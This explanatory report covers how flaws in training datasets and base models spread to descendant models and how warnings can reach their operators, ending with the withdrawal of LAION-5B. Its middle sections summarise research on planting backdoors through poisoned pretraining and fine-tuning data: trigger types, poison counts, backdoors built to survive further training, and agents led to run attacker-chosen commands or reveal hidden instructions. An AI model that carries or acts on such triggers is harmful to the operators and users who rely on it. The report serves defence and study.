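# Warning downstream users when a flaw is found in a training dataset or base model

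## What must happen for a warning to travel down a model's lineage?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) usually build on a model that someone else has trained or a dataset that someone else has collected, and other people then build on the result. A flaw in an early model or dataset can therefore turn up in hundreds of later ones, run by people who have no contact with whoever made the original. Downstream warning means finding those people, telling them about the flaw and getting their systems repaired. Software companies have done this with security bugs for decades, but the practice is much less settled for models and datasets.

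Suppose a university group publishes a large collection of web text. A laboratory trains a model on it and releases the model for anyone to download. A stranger trains that model further on customer-service conversations and uploads the new version, and a company runs that version on its support site. A year later, a security researcher discovers that someone planted a few hundred documents in the original collection that make models trained on it misbehave when a certain phrase appears. The university group and the company have never heard of each other.

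### The lineage graph

A model's lineage is the record of which datasets and models it came from, usually drawn as a directed graph. Each dataset, model or application is a node, and an arrow runs from each node to whatever someone made from it. The datasets and models that a model came from are upstream of it, and whatever people make from it or run on it is downstream. A node's descendants are all the nodes you can reach by following the arrows from it, in one step or several. The invented case has three arrows (dataset to first model, first model to second, second model to support site), and news of the poisoning has to travel along all of them.

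The arrows differ in what they pass from one model to the next. *Fine-tuning* trains an existing model, the base model, on new data and produces a new set of weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. An *adapter* is a small file of extra weights added to the base model without changing its existing ones. A *merge* combines the weights of several models, typically by averaging, without further training, so it can inherit a flaw from any of them. A *quantised copy* stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. A *distilled* model is a smaller "student" trained to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher"; as *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out, it depends on both the teacher and the dataset used for the imitation. A *deployment*, at the end of the chain, is a product or service that runs one of these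 models.

Most of what researchers know about the shape of these graphs comes from model hubs, sites that host models and datasets for download. Hugging Face, the largest, listed 3,265,679 models on 23 November 2026, according to *Spanner* (2026). In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped 1.86 million of the models then on the site. One ordinary family in their study, IBM's Granite 3.1, had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model (five fine-tunes and 13 quantised copies), and only two of those 18 had descendants. So nearly all the later growth came from models that other people had published, not directly from IBM's.

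Many models also share a few ancestors. In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) traced 98,436 of the 109,211 models they collected back to 161 ancestors, an average of about 600 descendants each. The longest chain of fine-tunes was 40 steps long. One flaw near the top of a lineage can therefore affect many models, but a warning system that covered those 161 models well would already cover most of the sample.

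How many descendants a model has depends on which kinds of dependency one counts. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it starts from another model's weights. Sharing an architecture or code does not qualify, so under this definition a distilled student is not a descendant of its teacher. In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) count 13 kinds of dependency, including models that write, label or filter another model's training data and models that grade its answers. Their map of OLMo 3, an openly documented language model, has 681 nodes and 1,357 arrows, and across the 15 model families they mapped, some ancestors are nine steps away. The broader count is safer for warnings because a flaw can spread through training data even when no weights are passed on. Anthropic reported that an early version of Claude 4 repeated false statements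 that Claude 3 had made up, because pages containing Claude 3's output had slipped into the web data used for training.

### What can be wrong upstream

Poisoned data contains examples planted by an attacker to change a model's behaviour, often only when some trigger appears in the input. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* cites one experiment that put the cost of poisoning a web-scale dataset at $60, and another in which tampering with 0.01% of a training set was enough to install a hidden trigger, or backdoor. Wrong labels are usually honest mistakes, such as a photograph of a wolf filed under "dog". Ma and colleagues could confirm only 18 dataset problems from user discussions on Hugging Face, two of them labelling errors. They attributed the small number mainly to the lack of systematic reporting.

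Benchmark contamination means that test questions have leaked into the training data. The model's score then overstates its ability, which harms whoever chose the model for that score. Illegal or withdrawn content is material that nobody should have distributed, or that its owners later want removed. In the Google talk *Reliable Data for Large ML Models*, McGlohon lists data "later deemed unacceptable to use" alongside corrupted and mislabelled data. This problem differs from the others because a model trained on such content may work perfectly well.

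Unsafe model files are closer to an ordinary software bug. Some file formats, notably Python's pickle, let a file run arbitrary code on the computer that opens it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) studied 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security scanner had flagged for this and related threats. Finally, faulty model behaviour covers bias, invented facts, leaks of personal information and anything else a model does wrong, whatever the cause. The Claude case is one example.

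The kind of flaw determines which links in a model's lineage matter for a warning. Malicious code in a pickle file goes wherever someone copies or loads that file, but a student model trained only on the original model's answers will not contain it. A contaminated benchmark concerns everyone who relied on the score, including people who never downloaded the model. The effects of poisoned training data may or may not survive further fine-tuning. A sender who knows that a descendant exists but not how it was made can tell its operator little more than that it might be affected.

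### From discovery to repair

For a warning to lead to a repair, someone has to identify the flaw, list the descendant models and contact the people who operate them. Each operator then has to check whether their model is affected and repair it if so, and someone has to confirm that the repair worked.

Flaws in models and datasets are harder to identify than flaws in ordinary software, for which a public catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each known vulnerability a number. Ma and colleagues found no such catalogue for models and datasets, so they searched user discussions. Human reviewers found that 393 of the 4,407 reports that matched the search keywords, about 9%, described a real risk. Someone who confirms a flaw can publish an advisory, a notice that identifies the flaw, the affected versions and the remedy.

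One way to list a flawed model's descendants is for its publisher to trace forward from it. On Hugging Face, this relies mostly on model cards, the documentation pages that publishers attach to their models, which have a field for naming the base model. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation explains how to fill it in, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* calls a system traceable when people can list and verify all the ancestors and descendants of any item in it. AI falls well short of that. When investigators found illegal images in the LAION-5B dataset, no software linked the dataset to the models trained on it.

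Operators can also start from their own systems and trace the components inside them. Software companies do this with a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software and how they depend on each other. An AI-BOM extends the list to models, datasets and how they were made. An operator with a good inventory can check published advisories against it, without the publisher having to know who the operator is. However, AI-BOMs "have not yet gathered large-scale adoption", according to *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026).

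A published warning must also reach downstream users, who may not look where it is posted. In the data Nguyen and colleagues gathered, security warnings stay on the flagged model's own page, even when other people's code references the model. They found references to 3,757 of the flagged models in 5,040 public repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub.

An operator who receives a warning has to work out whether their own model has the flaw. Ajibode and colleagues surveyed 50 people who publish models and 95 who use them in applications, and asked what they do when a parent model turns out to have a bias or a security flaw. Both groups relied more on testing their model's behaviour than on tracing its dependencies; one publisher's answer was to "run targeted evaluations on my model". Testing is a sensible way to check for a bias but a weak way to check for a backdoor, since a model can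 pass every standard test and still respond to a trigger that only the attacker knows. An operator warned of a backdoor would do better to rely on the model's lineage than on tests, if that lineage has been recorded.

Confirmation is the easiest part to skip. Without it, the sender knows how many warnings went out but not how many faulty systems are still running.

Because each step works only on what the previous step passed along, the share of affected models that ends up repaired is a product:

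share repaired = t × c × r

Here t is the share of affected models that are traceable, c is the share of traceable models whose operators are reachable, and r is the share of those models that the operators repair. Suppose, for illustration, that a flaw affects 1,000 models and that t is 60%, c is 80% and r is 40%. Then 600 models are traceable, the operators of 480 hear about the flaw, and 192 models get repaired. The other 808 keep the flaw, even though none of the three rates looks very low by itself.

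The product t × c is the reach of the warning, 48% in this example, and it limits the share of models that can be repaired. Even if every operator who heard about the flaw repaired it, 520 models would still be faulty. Perfect tracing alone would bring the number repaired to 320 and perfect contact alone to 240. A more detailed version could split r into the share of warned operators who check their model and the share of those who then repair it. If these were 80% and 50%, r would still be 40%.

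This arithmetic uses conditional rates, and a rate measured in one group may not hold in another. People who document where their model came from are probably also more likely to read warnings and act on them. If so, better tracing would add models whose operators are less responsive, and the true gain would be less than 320. The formula also counts every model equally, though use is very uneven. Nguyen and colleagues identified 419 fine-tunes of flagged models, with 22,963 downloads in total. The 24 fine-tunes of a single sentiment classifier accounted for 11,925 of those downloads, so repairing them could matter more than repairing all the others.

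A warning's reach also depends heavily on whether the sender contacts every descendant directly or relies on each publisher to tell the next. Suppose each publisher passes a warning on with a probability of one half, again an invented figure. The warning then reaches a model four steps down one time in sixteen. The Granite family is deep enough for this to matter, and a warning would almost never reach the end of a chain of 40 fine-tunes.

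### Dependence by reference and by copy

Some descendants can receive a fix without anyone reading a warning. An application that depends on a model *by reference* holds only the model's name and fetches the file from the hub. According to Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* guide, the software fetches the latest version unless the user asks for a particular one. Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* explains that if the publisher has since replaced the file, a new request for the latest version downloads the replacement and keeps the old copy on disk. So when a publisher corrects a model in place, the correction can reach such an application the next time it loads the model.

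A descendant that depends *by copy* has its own weights, so correcting the base model doesn't change an existing fine-tune. Its maker would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected base. Hong and colleagues draw a similar distinction between dynamic dependencies, which stay live while the system runs, and static ones, where a developer uses the source once.

| Descendant | What it holds | Effect when the publisher corrects the parent in place |
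|---|---|---|
| Application that loads the model by name | Only the name | The corrected file arrives at the next load, unless the application asks for a fixed version |
| Adapter | A small file that works only alongside the base model | The base can change underneath it, and the pair may then misbehave |
| Fine-tune with full weights | Its own altered weights | None; the maker has to train again |
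| Merge | A blend of several parents' weights | None; the maker has to merge again |
| Quantised copy | The parent's weights at lower precision | None; the maker has to convert again |
| Distilled model | Its own weights, trained on the teacher's outputs | None; the maker has to distil again |

Adapters need the base model at run time, which looks like dependence by reference, but *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* warns that an adapter behaves unpredictably on any version of the base other than the one it was trained against. This means that correcting the base can break the adapter. Many publishers avoid this problem by also offering a merged model that runs without a separate base. *Pramana* (2026), a fine-tuning project on logical reasoning, released an adapter, a merged model and quantised copies. People who download different forms of the model may therefore need different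 instructions when the base turns out to be flawed.

Dependence by reference is also risky because harmful updates arrive as automatically as fixes. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a hypothetical hospital in which the supplier of a speech-to-text model releases an update that is better overall but mishears a few medical terms from doctors with certain accents. The errors enter patient records, and a separate model that uses those records to screen for sepsis starts to fail, with nobody well placed to see why. An attacker who gains control of a model's page could cause similar harm on purpose. To reduce that risk, rule *B615* in Bandit, a tool that scans Python code for security problems, flags any Hugging Face download that does not name one exact, unchangeable version. The advice is sound, but it makes the reference work much like a copy. An application that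 follows it won't receive later fixes until someone changes the version number, and that person needs a warning to know there is a reason to change it.

Even an application that always fetches the latest version of a model won't get the fix if it is published under a new name. Hugging Face lets publishers link to a successor from the old model's page, through a field called new_version. People who visit the page will see the link, but the documentation doesn't describe a redirect for software that requests the old name.

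The sentiment classifier with 24 fine-tunes had more than 655,000 downloads, and Nguyen and colleagues found references to it in 449 code repositories and 82 hosted applications. A scanner had flagged its weights file as able to run code when loaded. If the publisher had replaced that file, many of the applications could have picked up the new one automatically, but the fine-tunes could not have. Only four of the 24 had moved to SafeTensors, a format that stores weights without executable code, and some of those four may have switched because of newer software defaults rather than a warning.

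In the invented case at the start, only the last of the three arrows is a reference. The laboratory would have to retrain its base model on cleaned data, and the stranger would have to notice, fine-tune again, and upload the repaired model under the old name. The company's server could then pick it up, but only if the company has not pinned an earlier version.

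## Which upstream flaws survive in the models built on them?

If a backdoor in a laboratory's base model fades when someone else fine-tunes the model, retraining the fine-tuned model to remove it is wasted effort. Who should get a warning therefore depends on whether the flaw survives steps like fine-tuning. If the laboratory warns the maker of every descendant model, many will look for a flaw their model doesn't have and may ignore the next warning, but if it warns too few makers, affected models will stay in use.

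Suppose 1,000 models are built on a base model, and a flaw survives in 100 of them. Warning the makers of all 1,000 has a *recall* of 100%, because it covers every affected model, but a *precision* of 10%, because nine in ten recipients have nothing to repair. If the publisher instead warns only the makers of the 150 models that look most exposed, and 80 of these have the flaw, precision rises to 53% but recall falls to 80%, because the makers of the other 20 flawed models get no warning.

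How much imprecision is tolerable depends on the costs. Let p be the probability that a particular descendant has the flaw, C the cost of checking it, and H the harm to expect if a faulty model goes on running. A warning is worth sending when

p × H > C

If a check costs $500 and a working backdoor would do $50,000 of damage, it makes sense to warn anyone whose model has more than a 1% chance of containing it. If the flaw only makes answers a little worse and would do $1,000 of damage, the threshold is 50%. The rule is crude because it assumes that the check always finds the flaw, which is a bad assumption for backdoors, and ignores that false alarms make people pay less attention to later warnings. But it does show what to look for in the experiments, namely a rough value of p for each kind of flaw and a test that keeps C small.

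Sometimes we can tell whether a flaw survives without running an experiment, as with exact copies of an unsafe model file. Survival is much harder to judge for poisoned data, which researchers have studied most.

### Poisoned training data

In the invented case, an attacker planted a few hundred documents in a large collection of web text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute that tested whether a large amount of clean text would drown out so few documents. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights), and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish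 after a trigger phrase.

Adding 100 poisoned documents to the training text failed to create the backdoor, but 250 created it in models of every size tested, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. So a publisher who finds a few hundred poisoned documents in a dataset can't assume that the large models trained on it are safe.

The same study has less evidence on persistence. The team took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, and then trained it further on clean text. The backdoor weakened slowly over at least 1,700 more training steps. How fast it weakened depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned examples, but not in a way they could predict. In one of the three mixtures they tried, the backdoor weakened faster at first than in another, but was the stronger of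 the two after 3,000 steps.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors survive post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and they called earlier findings on it "inconclusive". Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that backdoors that make a model output gibberish survived two common kinds of post-training, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) found that larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors, but those backdoors were not planted during pretraining, the first stage of training on web text.

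In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) each, with 0.1% of the text poisoned to plant a backdoor. They then put every model through post-training on clean data, which consisted of imitating good answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The finished models were agents that carry out requests by running commands on a computer, and the backdoor made them run a command chosen by the attacker.

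The team gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt containing the trigger, and counted a success if at least one attempt produced the command. One trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was ordinary text that could turn up in a user's own request. These are the success rates after all post-training, for the more effective of two ways of writing the poisoned documents:

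| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary-text trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Clean post-training barely changed the strongest backdoor's success rate, which was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. But when the team wrote the poisoned documents the other way, the final rate for the same trigger and model size was 3.2%. A sender who knows only that a dataset contains poison therefore can't tell whether p is close to zero or close to one.

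Success also rose with model size in every configuration, with no sign of levelling off. Commercial models are far larger than 4 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues expect them to be at least as vulnerable, though nobody has run this experiment at that scale.

Planting a backdoor seems to be easier than getting it into a finished product. When the team cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500 and used the rare-string trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to produce gibberish. The two behaviours are too different for a strict comparison, but the gap is a reason not to assume that 250 documents would compromise a deployed assistant.

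The backdoor had a low success rate right after pretraining, because the models had not yet learned the format of a conversation. It emerged during the first stage of post-training. A publisher could therefore test a base model, find almost nothing, and wrongly reassure the people who had fine-tuned it.

### Backdoors under further fine-tuning

Unlike a laboratory with a full post-training programme, someone who downloads a finished model and trains it on customer-service conversations usually has a small dataset meant to teach one task. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) imitated this situation in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, using three small models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They planted backdoors tied to a sentiment-classification task and then fine-tuned each model twice. The first round used clean examples of the same task, as a cautious user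 might in the hope of removing any backdoor. The second taught programming and mathematics, with some clean sentiment examples mixed in.

The simplest backdoor mostly disappeared. Its success rate fell from 87% to 4% after the first round and 2% after the second in a Llama model, and from 46% to zero in the larger of two Qwen models. The rate in the smaller Qwen model was still 70% after the first round, so, unlike in the pretraining experiments, larger models did not retain backdoors better. A backdoor that the team installed by editing the weights directly started weaker, at 49% to 69%, but fine-tuning had little effect on it, and it ended between 51% and 55%. The team designed the last type to survive by making ordinary training on the task strengthen the backdoor too. It still worked 99% to 100% of the time after both rounds in all three models.

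Part of that durability came from good practice, so a developer who takes care to preserve a base model's abilities may also preserve a backdoor. When Cui and colleagues left the sentiment examples out of the second round for the larger Qwen model, the backdoor's success rate fell to 67%, but accuracy on sentiment also fell, to 81%. Putting the examples back raised accuracy to 88% and the backdoor's success rate to 100%. Freezing part of the weights, another common way to preserve a model's existing abilities, also kept the backdoor's success rate at 100%.

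Other results fall between these extremes. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model reveal its hidden instructions. It still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated news-classification task. The fine-tuned model classified news with 91.55% accuracy, against 91.68% for one built on a clean base, so its accuracy would not have alerted its maker to the backdoor. A survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), reports earlier work in which backdoors planted through instruction data stayed highly active after fine-tuning on other datasets. It also lists an attack in which the backdoor emerges only after a user fine-tunes the model.

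Whether a backdoor survives in a downstream model probably depends more on the attacker's skill than on anything the downstream developer did. Crude backdoors often fade with further training, but carefully made ones don't, and whoever discovers a backdoor will rarely be sure which kind it is. Since the harm can be large, the sensible policy is to warn everyone whose model contains weights from the poisoned one. Having since trained the model on their own data is a poor reason for recipients to ignore the warning.

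A developer who knows the trigger can test for the flaw by trying it, but a close guess doesn't help. When Souly and colleagues tried phrases that looked similar to the real trigger, the models behaved normally. General ability tests don't reveal the flaw either. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean model, and without the trigger the agents produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples.

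A developer can instead monitor the model in use. Cui and colleagues tested an existing detector, based on a model's internal activity, on their most durable backdoor. It caught 99% of inputs containing the trigger but also flagged 10% of harmless inputs. On a support site with 10,000 ordinary requests a day, that would be 1,000 false alarms. For agents, Hu and colleagues favour checking each action before it runs and giving the agent as few permissions as possible, which limits the damage even if nobody finds the trigger.

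### Safety weaknesses and bias

Fine-tuned models can inherit accidental flaws as well as deliberately planted ones. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared several base models, with five fine-tunes of each, and found that a fine-tune shares more jailbreak weaknesses (ways to get a model to break its safety rules) with its own base model than with unrelated base models. A weakness found in a base model is therefore evidence that its fine-tunes have it too.

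When tests have exposed a flaw in a base model, downstream developers can check their own models for it with little effort by rerunning those tests. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, recommend safety regression tests, which compare a model's behaviour before and after a change, whenever someone adapts a model, because fine-tuning can itself remove safeguards. If a fine-tuned model fails, its developer can tell whether the problem was inherited or introduced by fine-tuning only by comparing it with the base model.

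Bias passes down less directly. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) found that when a provider builds a definition of fairness into a base model, developers who fine-tune that model face a different trade-off between performance and fairness from developers who start elsewhere. This holds even if the downstream developers care about a different definition of fairness, so a developer who corrects a bias may have to give up more accuracy on one base model than on another.

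Hopkins and colleagues also formally describe the worst case. If someone changes one or more ancestors of a downstream model v, and v's developer cannot restore its earlier behaviour, control over v is "dispersed" among the organisations upstream. A developer who is warned of a problem in that situation must either change supplier or rely on somebody else to fix it.

A useful warning about bias specifies the affected groups and the kind of error. The recipient can then measure error rates for those groups on their own task, where the bias would do harm. A list of the datasets and models that a model was built on can't replace that measurement, because the fine-tuning data may have reduced the bias or made it worse.

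### Deleted data

If a publisher removes copyrighted or private material from a dataset and a laboratory retrains its base model without that material, every fine-tune of the old base is out of date. Redoing them all would be expensive, and some would come out almost unchanged.

Struckman's MIT thesis, *When Should Model Updates Propagate?* (2025), examines when downstream retraining is necessary. The experiments test image classifiers on recognising dog breeds and aircraft manufacturers. The effect of deleting data from the base model's training set depended strongly on how that data related to the downstream task. For instance, losing thousands of dog photographs could make a base model worse at distinguishing two kinds of terrier, but might not noticeably affect a classifier that tells Boeings from Airbuses.

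"Related to the task" is too vague to serve as a rule, so Struckman looked for a number that predicts when a deletion matters. The obvious candidates were not good enough:

- Accuracy, and the related F1 score, which combines precision and recall, failed to separate deletions that mattered from those that didn't. A single score can hide a lot. Two classifiers that each get 900 of 1,000 photographs right could disagree about as many as 200 of them.
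- Output divergence measures how far a model's predicted probabilities move after the deletion. It was not a reliable guide either. One likely difficulty is that probabilities also move when someone retrains a model on identical data with a different random start, so some of the movement is noise.
- Embedding similarity looks inside the model. An embedding is the list of numbers by which a model represents an image, and one can compare the lists before and after a deletion. This was also inadequate by itself. If all the embeddings rotate together, each one looks different although the relations between them are intact; and an average over all images can conceal a large change in one breed.

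The explanations in that list are general properties of these measures, and they may not be the whole reason for the failures in the thesis. Struckman's alternative keeps the embeddings but describes how they are distributed as a whole. It uses a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the embeddings as a set of overlapping clouds:

p(z) = π₁N(z; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_K N(z; μ_K, Σ_K)

Here z is an embedding, K is the number of clouds, and N is the bell-shaped normal distribution in many dimensions. Each cloud k has a centre μ_k, a spread Σ_k and a share π_k of the total, and the shares add up to one. In the dog task, a cloud might correspond roughly to a breed or a group of similar breeds.

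An information-theoretic measure then expresses how much one such distribution differs from another. The best-known is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra information needed to describe data from one distribution as if it came from the other. For two one-dimensional Gaussian clouds with the same standard deviation σ and centres a distance d apart, it equals d²/(2σ²). A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation gives 0.005, and a shift of two standard deviations gives 2. The divergence therefore stays near zero for small shifts but is much larger when a cloud moves far enough to overlap a neighbouring one.

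Struckman reports high accuracy and high recall for the measure. It doesn't need the retrained downstream model, so a developer can use it to decide whether retraining is necessary. High recall means the measure misses few of the deletions that matter, but it doesn't guarantee few false alarms. If 5 deletions in 100 matter and a test flags those 5 plus 5 harmless ones, its recall is 100% and its accuracy is 95%, but half of its warnings are wrong.

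In language models too, a deletion probably matters more to some descendants than to others, and a stable test score is probably weak evidence that nothing has changed. The measure itself is much less certain to transfer, because a support chatbot answers open-ended questions, whereas a breed classifier has a fixed list of answers and a clear subject. The chatbot may draw on a deleted web page for its facts, for its tone or not at all. Someone would have to repeat the experiment on text, with deletions spread across many topics, before a publisher could use such a measure to decide whom to leave off a warning list.

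The measure also covers only technical effects. If the deleted material was illegal, or its owner has withdrawn permission, the maker of the aircraft classifier may still need to know, even if the classifier's behaviour would hardly change. The measure also works poorly for poisoned data, because it is based on how ordinary inputs are distributed, and a backdoor is meant to leave a model's behaviour on those inputs unchanged.

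### Traits that pass from teacher to student

Distilled models can inherit flaws that may not be found by searching their training data. When Claude 4 picked up Claude 3's invented facts, a search could have found the false statements in the training text. But in 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pass on a trait through data that never mentions it, an effect they called subliminal learning.

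*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues. They instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, then give it an unrelated task, such as continuing a list of numbers that begins 845, 778, 982. They train a student model on the resulting lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes says cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in an open Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Later work found it in one of Google's small Gemma models.

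Harmful traits can pass from teacher to student in the same way as a fondness for cats. Liu, Dong and Fan (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measured a 29.55% rate of malicious responses passing to students. They argue that the teacher's bias leaves slight statistical preferences in its output, and that each training step on that output moves the student a little further in the same direction. When they limited movement in that direction during training, the rate fell to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the main task. This is encouraging for people about to distil a model, but it doesn't help with students that already exist.

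Cloud and colleagues found that hidden traits did not transfer between models that had started from different random weights, which suggested that teacher and student must share a base model. If that had held, a publisher could have limited a warning about hidden traits to students built on the teacher's base model.

Later work has weakened this condition. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), transfer is still most consistent when both models come from the same base model, but Draganov and colleagues have since found it between different models when the teacher answers a broad range of questions. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) concludes that teacher and student need not share starting weights, training text, size or architecture. A trait can also pass from one model to a different one but not back.

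Some of those later students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next token, which carry far more information than a list of numbers. So the finding doesn't mean that any text a model writes will pass on its quirks. Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a popular way of fine-tuning through small adapters, while *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found that the effect can occur without them.

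A lineage record that lists only parent weights will miss flaws that a student model picks up from a teacher's outputs. To support warnings, the record should also list the teacher and its version, the base model of each, and whether the student learned from the teacher's text or its probabilities. Filtering the training data for mentions of the trait can't replace this record, because Cloud and colleagues found that a trait can transfer through data that never mentions it. A developer who has been warned about a specific trait can ask the student model about it, but would be unlikely to think of asking without the warning.

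### A triage table

The likelihoods here are rough judgements of p for a descendant when the sender knows only its lineage. Those for wrong labels and leaked benchmark questions are based on reasoning alone. The suggestion to use private test questions comes from Hashemi Natanzi and Tang.

| Flaw upstream | Likelihood of inheritance | Test a downstream developer can run | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
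| Backdoor from poisoned pretraining data | Anywhere from near zero to over 90%; higher in larger models | Try the trigger, if known; otherwise check and restrict the model's actions | Good up to 4 billion parameters; untested in the largest models |
| Backdoor planted in a released model | Low for crude ones, near certain for durable ones | Try the trigger, if known; screen inputs and accept false alarms | Moderate; mostly small models |
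| Jailbreak weakness | High | Rerun the base model's safety tests | Moderate; several model families |
| Bias | Uncertain; the base affects the cost of correcting it | Measure error rates by group on the actual task | Limited |
| Deleted data | High if close to the task, low if remote from it | Compare the old and new base models' embeddings of the task's own data | Limited; two image tasks |
| Wrong labels | Probably higher the closer they are to the task | Measure accuracy on a sample relabelled by hand | No direct experiment |
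| Hidden trait of a teacher model | Possible; most consistent with a shared base | Question the student about the named trait | Good that it happens; disputed as to when |
| Unsafe model file | Certain for exact copies | Scan the file | Strong |
| Leaked benchmark questions | Probably high | Score the model on new, private questions | No direct experiment |

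## What happened when flawed datasets were withdrawn?

Since 2019, publishers have withdrawn several widely used datasets because of problems with their contents. These cases come closer than any laboratory experiment to showing what a warning achieves downstream. The best documented case is LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to web images, with captions, that the German non-profit LAION compiled for training image models.

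LAION distributed captions and links to images, but not the images themselves. A laboratory that wanted to train on them had to download each image from the website that hosted it. If a website deleted an image, later users of the list could no longer download it, but laboratories that had already done so still had their copies.

### How LAION-5B came down

In August 2022, someone reported an entry in LAION-5B to Hugging Face because its caption seemed to describe child sexual abuse. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023), an engineer who had worked on the dataset replied seven months later. The engineer wrote that the link was dead, but that they had removed it anyway because of the caption.

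The AI researcher Alex Champandard noticed that report and tipped off David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory. Thiel's team started work in about September 2023. They could not look at the images, because US law makes it a crime to view or search for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Instead, they sent links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's fingerprint with those of known abuse images, and passed the hits to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity that may legally check them. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) reported that the team had found 3,226 suspected instances and that outside bodies had confirmed 1,008 of them.

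LAION took the dataset offline on 19 December 2023, the day before the report's official publication date. LAION (2024) later complained that it had learned of the report from Bloomberg only one day before release, although Stanford had known about the problem for "many weeks or even months". Security researchers normally tell the supplier of a flawed product first, and LAION argued that Stanford should have done the same.

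Thiel confirmed to 404 Media that he had not contacted LAION, and said the study wasn't "some kind of gotcha". He came closest to giving a reason in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, where he said that the person who first brought the problem to Stanford had already tried and failed to get someone to act. Stanford's researchers did privately report the image addresses to C3P and its US counterpart, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, so that the images would be removed from the web (Stanford Internet Observatory, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*).

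LAION's complaint seems partly fair. LAION took the dataset down within about a day of learning of the report, so an earlier message would probably have prevented some downloads that autumn. But a clean dataset still wouldn't have been ready by December, since the repair took another eight months.

In the meantime, people who already held copies had little guidance. In a notice on its website dated 19 December, LAION (2023) announced that it was temporarily taking down its datasets and added that data protection law required the immediate deletion of the illegal material. LAION later said it had urged everyone to delete the dataset or remove the suspect links themselves, but the notice is less direct than that and could not list the entries to remove. In PBS's *Study shows AI image generators are being trained on explicit photos*, Thiel advised people who had built training sets from LAION-5B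 to "delete them or work with intermediaries to clean the material". Deleting everything was the only option a small laboratory could carry out alone, because checking a copy by eye would itself have been illegal in many places.

### A repair that hides what it removes

Thiel had at first hoped for something like the obvious repair, a new version of the list without the bad links. But he told Hendrix that the datasets sit in repositories that record every change. Anyone could have compared the two versions and found a couple of thousand addresses of abuse images. Most flaws call for a precise advisory, but here one would have helped offenders find the images.

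LAION responded by deleting far more than it needed to. It first looked for matches using hashes, which are short strings computed from a file or link that can be compared without revealing the content. C3P and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, supplied more than 16 million hashes of known abuse images and links, and Thiel supplied another 3,114. LAION compared these with its own hashes and found 2,236 matches, including Stanford's 1,008. It could do this without opening any links because it had hashed the whole dataset in early 2023 to stop attackers from replacing the linked images with poisoned ones.

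LAION also removed every entry that an automatic classifier had scored as very likely to be unsafe and that had suspicious keywords in its text. It released the result as Re-LAION-5B on 30 August 2024, in two versions. The first leaves out about 65 million of the original entries, and the second, which has a stricter filter for sexual content, leaves out about 176 million.

Someone with an old copy can clean it by comparison. Let O be the old list, N the new list and S the holder's own dataset, which may be a small selection from O with other material added. The holder deletes

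S ∩ (O \ N)

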